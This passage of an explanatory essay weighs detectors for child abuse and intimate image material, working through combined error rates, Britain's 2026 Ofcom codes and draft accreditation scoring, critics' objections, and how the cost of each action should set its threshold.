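The formula becomes exact if *b* is the second detector's recall on the items the first one missed. A company considering a second detector should therefore test it on the first one's misses, because a high score on a general test may come from items the company already catches.

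False alarms also add up when either detector can raise a flag. The alternative is to flag an item only when both detectors agree, which removes most false alarms but misses more harmful items. These invented figures assume that the detectors make independent mistakes:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | False alarms per 10 million harmless items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First detector alone | 80% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
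| Second detector alone | 70% | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Either detector | 94% | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| Both detectors | 56% | 0.00005% | 5 |

Shared mistakes also affect the number of false alarms. If both detectors wrongly flag the same 1,000 family bath-time photographs, the "either" rule produces 14,000 false alarms instead of 15,000, but the "both" rule produces 1,000 instead of five.

### Britain's rules in 2026

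Britain now recommends several of these layers, but it recommends both matching and detection of new material only for CSAM images. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, and Ofcom's codes of practice describe how. Companies don't have to follow the codes. Those that do count as complying with the law, while the others must record what they do instead and explain how it meets their duties, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 1-3* (2026; CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse).

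In May 2026, Ofcom recommended that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. It wants them to use a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, the leading third-party one (Ofcom, *Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026). The measure covers explicit deepfakes (Ofcom, *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). On September 9, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the measures in place.

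Ofcom went further for CSAM on November 16. Its main decisions include wider hash matching for known CSAM, detection of CSAM images that nobody has previously identified, and hash matching for terrorist content (Ofcom, *Online Safety*, 2026). The culture department's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (DCMS, 2026) presents the measure on new CSAM as a separate code for "unknown content". Either House of Parliament can object within 40 days, according to the minister responsible (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). If neither does, the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them.

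Ofcom had also proposed automatic fraud detection, but dropped it. Martin reports that the regulator had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images. That phrase expresses a judgement rather than an error rate. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on detecting a wider range of harms. Until then, neither the May measure nor the November ones cover the detection of newly generated deepfakes of adults.

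The decision on fraud partly answers an objection from the lawyer Graham Smith. In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, Smith (2025) argued that detection software has access only to a post and perhaps some other data from the platform, while guilt often depends on facts elsewhere. This objection is stronger for fraud, where an honest investment offer and a fake one can use the same words, than for CSAM, where the picture alone is usually enough to decide.

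Smith also objected that the 2025 proposals set out a process for choosing and adjusting the technology but no concrete limits on its errors. Two platforms could follow the same process and choose different thresholds, so a user couldn't predict whether a lawful post would stay up. In his view, a rule that restricts speech has to be predictable before anyone can ask whether it is proportionate. Precise limits would answer this objection, but setting them would require error rates that nobody has yet measured independently.

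The measure on new CSAM leaves out private messages because the Act doesn't let Ofcom's codes recommend automated analysis of them. According to Martin, platforms may instead judge a whole encrypted group chat by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a British police report. Ofcom acknowledged that this could interfere significantly with users' privacy. A group's name is also weaker evidence about each member than a file they uploaded.

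Public file-sharing sites raise a different issue because people use them to store material as well as publish it. Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital rights organisation, noted that the proposals would affect file-storage and file-sharing services.

### Standards for detection tools

Ofcom can also issue a technology notice under the Act, ordering a particular company to use a particular kind of tool. The notice can cover private messages if it targets CSEA content, but only public content if it targets terrorism. Ofcom or an assessor it appoints must first accredit the tool against minimum standards of accuracy.

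Under Ofcom's draft *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (May 2026), developers seeking accreditation would answer questions about their tool's technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An assessor would give each answer five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, or no points. The score for each topic would be the points earned as a percentage of the maximum.

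A tool needs to score at least 80% for its performance measurements, 40% for every other topic and 60% for each of the four areas. If there were five questions about performance measurements, four strong answers and one limited one would score 21 out of 25, or 84%, and pass, while three strong and two limited answers would score 68% and fail.

The draft also requires an overall score of at least 60, calculated as

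0.3*T* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.1*M*,

where the letters stand for the scores in the four areas. This requirement has no effect. The weights add up to one, so any tool with at least 60 in every area automatically has at least 60 overall.

Developers have to report their false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum. The points mainly reward good evidence, so a mediocre detector with thorough records could score higher than a better one with poor records. One reason to leave out a fixed limit is that the number of false alarms depends on where a company uses the tool. But without one, accreditation can't assure users that a tool makes few mistakes.

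The standards also won't make developers' error rates comparable. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious crime in Britain, suggested testing tools on the same data, with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal items and a mix of real and synthetic images. The regulator Ofcom replied in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) that it couldn't easily tell whether developers had run such tests honestly. That is a good reason to have someone else run the tests, but not to let developers choose their own data, since they could be just as dishonest with that.

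Independent testing would be harder to arrange than audits. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that a scheme with independent tests would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million to set up, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for audits alone. Testers would also need lawful access to CSAM, and the extra demands might discourage developers from applying. Ofcom chose audits, whereas under American policy on DNA screening, NIST tests the software itself. NIST's testers don't need illegal images, however.

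Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society, Open Rights Group and the social media company X wanted accreditation to include an assessment of the effects on human rights. Ofcom replied that it would consider those effects before ordering a company to use a tool, when it would know which service and messages were involved. This order is reasonable, provided the later assessment uses error rates from that service. Ofcom says it would consider the false positive rate and whether to commission a compatibility test, but it hasn't committed to testing every time.

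Privacy campaigners warned that attackers might reconstruct images from their fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered recognisable thumbnails from some neural-network fingerprints, which supports part of this concern. X argued that scanning for particular content can't work without compromising end-to-end encryption. Ofcom declined to rule out in advance accrediting any type of technology.

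The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) followed on September 4 and came into force that month. By mid-November, Ofcom had not announced the accreditation of any tool.

### Setting thresholds by their consequences

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is harmful, *F* the cost of acting against a harmless case, and *M* the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when

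*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The costs below are invented, and only the ratio between them matters:

| Action | Cost if the case is harmless | Cost of not acting if it is harmful | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delay a DNA order for checks | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Block a file | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Close an account | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Report a person to the police | 400 | 20 | 95% |

Delaying a DNA order slows a researcher's work, while missing a harmful one could help somebody make a pathogen. Even so, at the British estimate of £73 per customer check, a supplier checking orders with a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful would spend about £73,000 for every harmful order it examined. The supplier pays for the checks but the public gets most of the benefit, so suppliers may check too little unless the law requires checks.

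Blocking a file is usually easy to reverse. Closing an account can cut someone off from their messages, photographs or income, and a police investigation can do lasting damage even if it clears the person. A company can use one detector for all these actions, but each action needs its own threshold. Amazon's loose threshold, for example, suited deleting pictures from its training data but not reporting them to NCMEC.

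Human review is most useful when a case is too suspicious to ignore but too uncertain for a severe response. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) asks companies to consider how far they trust their software, how serious the harm is, how a mistake would affect the user, and how quickly they could reverse it. A mistake might restrict someone's access to the service or cost them advertising or subscription income. Ofcom accepts less human checking if the software is reliable and a review would leave an intimate image online for longer.

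The November measures also call for stronger evidence when the consequence is more severe. Platforms should keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommendation feeds while they assess it, because a short absence from a feed does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Permanent bans are for adults whom a platform has found sharing CSAM or grooming children.

Under the Act, a platform treats content as illegal when it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content amounts to an offence, which is a lower standard than a criminal court uses. But platforms also have to report CSEA content to the NCA, so a mistaken judgement about a picture could lead to an investigation of the person who shared it.

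Even a correct match doesn't show why somebody has a file. People sometimes send CSAM to others to harass them, so Ofcom allows exceptions to the bans for victims and potentially for people who promptly report images they didn't want.
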